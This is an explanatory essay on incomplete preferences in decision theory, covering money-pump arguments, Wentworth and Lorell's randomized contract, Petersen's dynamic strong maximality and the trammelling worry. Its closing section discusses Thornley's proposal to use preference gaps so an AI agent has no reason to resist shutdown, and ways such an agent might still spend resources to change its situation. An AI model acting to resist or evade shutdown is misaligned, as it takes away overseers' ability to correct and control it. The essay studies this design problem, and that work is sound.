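John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. Their shared preferences over pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy therefore have the same structure as those over A, A− and B. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni.

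Before any offers arrive, they could agree that John will allow the first move and David the second. Each concession alone hurts the person who makes it, but together they give the pair another way to get from mushroom to pepperoni, which both of them want. But David may concede more than he gains if the pair gets many more chances to give up anchovy than to acquire it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore select the binding concessions at random when the agreement is signed. They choose the probabilities so that the pair is exactly as likely to end up with anchovy as before.

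They do not calculate these probabilities, but we can if we also assume that the pair starts with cheese and receives three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. An offer of the topping the pair already has changes nothing.

| Final topping | Both keep their vetoes | Both concede | Randomized contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
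| Anchovy | 16.8% | 15.2% | 16.8% |
| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 29.6% | 28.0% |
| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% |

If both concede, the chance of anchovy falls to 15.2 percent, and if only John does, it rises to 22.4 percent. Keeping it at 16.8 percent requires John to concede for certain and David to concede with probability 7/9. This contract moves 4.8 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni and changes nothing else, so both gain, no matter how strongly each prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

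The argument applies whenever an agent prefers one outcome to another but cannot rank a third against either, which is the pattern the small-improvement test detects. If an agent's preferences never form this pattern, we can give unranked outcomes the same utility without contradicting its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent must maximize a utility function to avoid dominated strategies, which are those that do worse than another strategy by the agent's own preferences.

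In the example, the contract puts anchovy between pepperoni and mushroom with probability 7/9, and otherwise ties it with pepperoni, above mushroom. The pair has a reason to adopt these added comparisons, but it comes from the offers they expect, not from their tastes. Neither David nor John would put anchovy between the other two, and the probabilities would change if the offers were different. Someone who later reads the completed order as a record of what they like would be wrong about both of them.

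### What the contract takes for granted

John and David consider only the next pizza when they use their vetoes, but all the later offers when they sign. Wentworth and Lorell call this inconsistent short-sightedness, but argue that it makes sense if a designer or evolution shapes the agent's preferences before trading starts.

A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* argues that money pumps give agents no reason to complete their preferences. A far-sighted agent can plan around the loss, and a short-sighted agent that takes A never learns that choosing B would have led to something better than A. The commenter compares the short-sighted agent's situation to not buying a lottery ticket that would have won. The argument is a good reply to the claim that agents will complete their own preferences, but it is less effective when a designer can see from outside what the agent is missing.

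If John and David also looked ahead while trading, they would have to value each pizza partly for what they could exchange it for. If many vegetarians want to swap sausage for mushroom, mushroom is valuable even to someone who dislikes it. Its value falls as time runs out, or if there turn out to be few vegetarians. Wentworth and Lorell grant that the contract would probably have to be a policy that responds to such changes, not a fixed preference order. They also assume that John and David expect the same offers. If the two expect different offers, there may be no probabilities that suit both, although they might be able to bet on their disagreement instead.

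The parties can also lose more by arranging a contract than they gain from it. On the utilities in the first table, each gains 0.048 units from the randomized contract, so neither should give up more than that to arrange it. Even a free contract may fail if each can misrepresent how much he cares, because a theorem by the economists Myerson and Satterthwaite shows that people with private information cannot always realize every gain from trade. One person with two conflicting values has no other party to bargain with, but she still needs some way to bind herself.

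Finally, the pair must answer each offer before they see the next one. If they have mushroom and are offered anchovy and then pepperoni, under the randomized contract they reach pepperoni with probability 7/9 and otherwise stop at anchovy. David's probability of conceding could be much lower in other markets. It would be only about 1/3 if the pair had each topping equally often but chances to move from anchovy to pepperoni were three times as common as chances to move from mushroom to anchovy. The contract would still be better than the vetoes, which is enough for the argument, but it would miss the improvement in most cases where one offer of each kind arrived in the right order.

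### Plan ahead and remember what was available

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) argues that an agent can avoid these losses without completing its preferences. His agent compares whole plans, each specifying what to do at every later choice, using a rule called *dynamic strong maximality*. The agent first discards any plan that is unacceptable given the others still available. If several plans remain, it also discards those that were worse than another plan at an earlier point.

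The word "strong" comes from Bradley's version of maximality, which differs from ordinary maximality only when preferences are not transitive. In his example, a teacher ranks Ann above Bob, finds Bob and Carol equally good, and cannot rank Ann against Carol. Ordinary maximality would let her give a prize to either Ann or Carol. Strong maximality also rules out Carol, because she is only as good as Bob, and Ann is better than Bob. Bradley proves that for a finite set of alternatives, strong maximality always leaves at least one option if and only if preferences are Suzumura consistent. For partial orders, which are transitive, "acceptable" means maximal.

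The person who starts with A can keep it, swap it for B and stop, or swap twice and end up with A−. The last plan is worse than keeping A, so the rule discards it. After swapping A for B, she therefore refuses to swap B for A−, because she could have kept A. Someone with the same preferences who started with B could accept that swap. Applying the rule therefore requires a record of which options were available earlier, and the table of outcomes does not include one.

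Now suppose she starts with A− and knows that she can swap it for B and then B for A. Keeping A− is worse than the plan that leads to A, so she must accept B. She may then keep B or swap it for A. She can get the improvement, which John and David miss under their vetoes, without adopting a ranking of B for use on other occasions, as they must under the contract.

Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even where its preferences would permit it. He studies three ways of looking ahead:

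- A naive agent picks a plan that looks acceptable from where it stands, and reconsiders at every step.
- A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them.
- A resolute agent picks a plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would later prefer to deviate.

Dynamic strong maximality makes naive and sophisticated agents invulnerable. Invulnerability needs no special proof for resolute agents, because they never carry out a plan that was worse than another when they chose it. Without the rule's second step, a sophisticated agent with gaps can pass up a sure gain. This is because it compares options locally, and two options such as A− and B may both be acceptable by themselves but not once A is also available.

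The theorems assume that the agent has Suzumura consistent preferences that stay the same throughout, and that it assigns a definite probability to each chance event. For naive agents, these probabilities must not depend on what the agent plans to do after the event. They would depend on its plans if somebody predicted its later choices and acted on the prediction. The proof for sophisticated agents does not need this restriction.

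The agent also has to know which choices may come. If it overlooks one, it may settle for A− and then discover that another path led to A. Complete preferences don't prevent this kind of mistake either. Leaving the gaps open therefore requires the agent to plan and remember, but it doesn't force a sure loss.

A rule that avoids losses could forbid more than it needs to, and so close gaps that could have stayed open. Petersen's later article, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, addresses this problem. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, it characterizes the most permissive preference-based rule that avoids losses for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences.

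### Do the gaps close over time?

Suppose the person chooses a job for each of two years. She can have A− or B in the first year and A or B− in the second. B− scores 2 for income and 7 for family time. She knows both sets of options in advance, and the two years count equally. Petersen uses an example of this form to answer a commenter.

| First year | Second year | Total income | Total family time |
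|---|---|---|---|
| A− | A | 19 | 3 |
| B | A | 13 | 10 |
| B | B− | 5 | 15 |
| A− | B− | 11 | 8 |

Taking A− and then B− is worse on both values than taking B and then A. She cannot rank the other three plans, so she may follow any of them. But if she takes A− in the first year, she must take A in the second to avoid the worse plan, even though she has no preference between A and B−.

Each of the three permitted plans also fits a complete ranking. Someone who cared mainly about income would choose A− and then A, and someone who cared mainly about family time would choose B and then B−. Someone who weighted the two equally would choose B and then A. An observer who sees only her choices can always describe her as having had one of these rankings all along.

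This is the worry Petersen calls *trammelling*, that an agent following his rule through enough choices may come to behave as if its preferences were complete. His answer for choices the agent foresees relies on Bradley's distinction between permitted and actual choices. All three plans were permitted, but no complete ranking permits all three. Such a ranking would have to tie A− with B and A with B−. But A is better than A−, so B− would be better than B, which contradicts her preferences.

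He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will arrive, but we cannot conclude that it prefers hay or that it will choose hay next time.

In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that this redefines the problem. On his reading, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so the completion happens all at once instead of gradually. Anyone who wants to control the agent will care about this behaviour, not about which other plans it could have picked.

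I think Wentworth is right about a single plan that covers every choice. If the agent can randomize among a finite number of plans, any plan that no other plan or mixture beats must maximize some weighted average of the two columns. Once the agent adopts such a plan, its behaviour fits a utility function. Petersen is right that the weights do not describe the agent's preferences, since another agent with the same preferences could pick a plan that fits different weights. This matters if we want to predict what the agent will do when it starts again, but not if we only want to predict the rest of its current plan.

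Petersen's answer does not cover choices that the agent never imagined, so he proves separate results for them. If she learns of new choices but no new outcomes, she is as free to choose as before. But new outcomes can close gaps. Suppose she picks B over A, believing that this is her last choice, and A− then unexpectedly becomes available. She must refuse A− because she could have had A, so she has to keep B even though she cannot rank it against A−.

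To limit how far this can go, Petersen sorts outcomes into classes. The agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class, but no two from different classes. He proves that the choice among the best outcomes of each class stays open, however many choices the agent faces. With A, A−, B and B−, one class contains A and A− and the other contains B and B−, so the choice between A and B stays open.

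That guarantee covers only one of the four gaps among these jobs, and whether the others close depends on what she has given up before. It also requires that the classes exist. If we add a job worth 1 on both values, she can compare it with both A and B but still can't compare A with B, so the jobs can't be divided into classes and the theorem doesn't apply.

Something similar happens when people let an arbitrary starting point influence one price and then set later prices to match it. *Choices without preferences* includes this "coherent arbitrariness" among the behaviours it explains by incomplete preferences. The later prices may merely be consistent with the first, even though they look like evidence of a settled scale.

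### Build a complete agent instead?

Someone can accept all of Petersen's theorems and still ask why we should build an agent with gaps in its preferences. We can usually construct an agent with complete preferences that follows the same plan as the agent with gaps and does equally well. The complete agent needs no special rule to remember what it has given up, and its choices are easier to calculate. This is a strong argument for completing the order if we know which choices will arise and care only about the results.

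The two agents differ when a new choice comes up. Suppose we give the complete agent equal weights for income and family time, so that A is worth 6 and B is worth 5.5. If it has B, it will always exchange it for A, even if the exchange lowers A's score on each value by 0.4. The agent with gaps has no reason to accept that loss to get A. The designer may have chosen equal weights only to settle one earlier decision, but the complete agent applies them to every later one.

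In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proposes using such gaps so that an AI agent has no preference between being shut down earlier or later, and therefore no reason to spend resources resisting shutdown. Petersen agrees that gaps alone are not enough. They remove a reason to spend resources but don't forbid it, since an agent that has B and cannot rank it against A may still give up a small amount of resources to swap B for A.

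Gaps also don't keep an agent where it is. An agent that starts with A− will swap it for B if it foresees that it can then exchange B for A, even though it cannot rank A− against B. Commenters on Petersen's post saw this as a serious problem for proposals like Thornley's, because an agent might move between incomparable situations to reach a better version of the one it started in. Petersen answers that the agent may still end up with either A or B. But a designer who wants the agent to stay with A− unless it is offered something it prefers has to add a rule such as John and David's veto, and the agent will then miss the chance to reach A.
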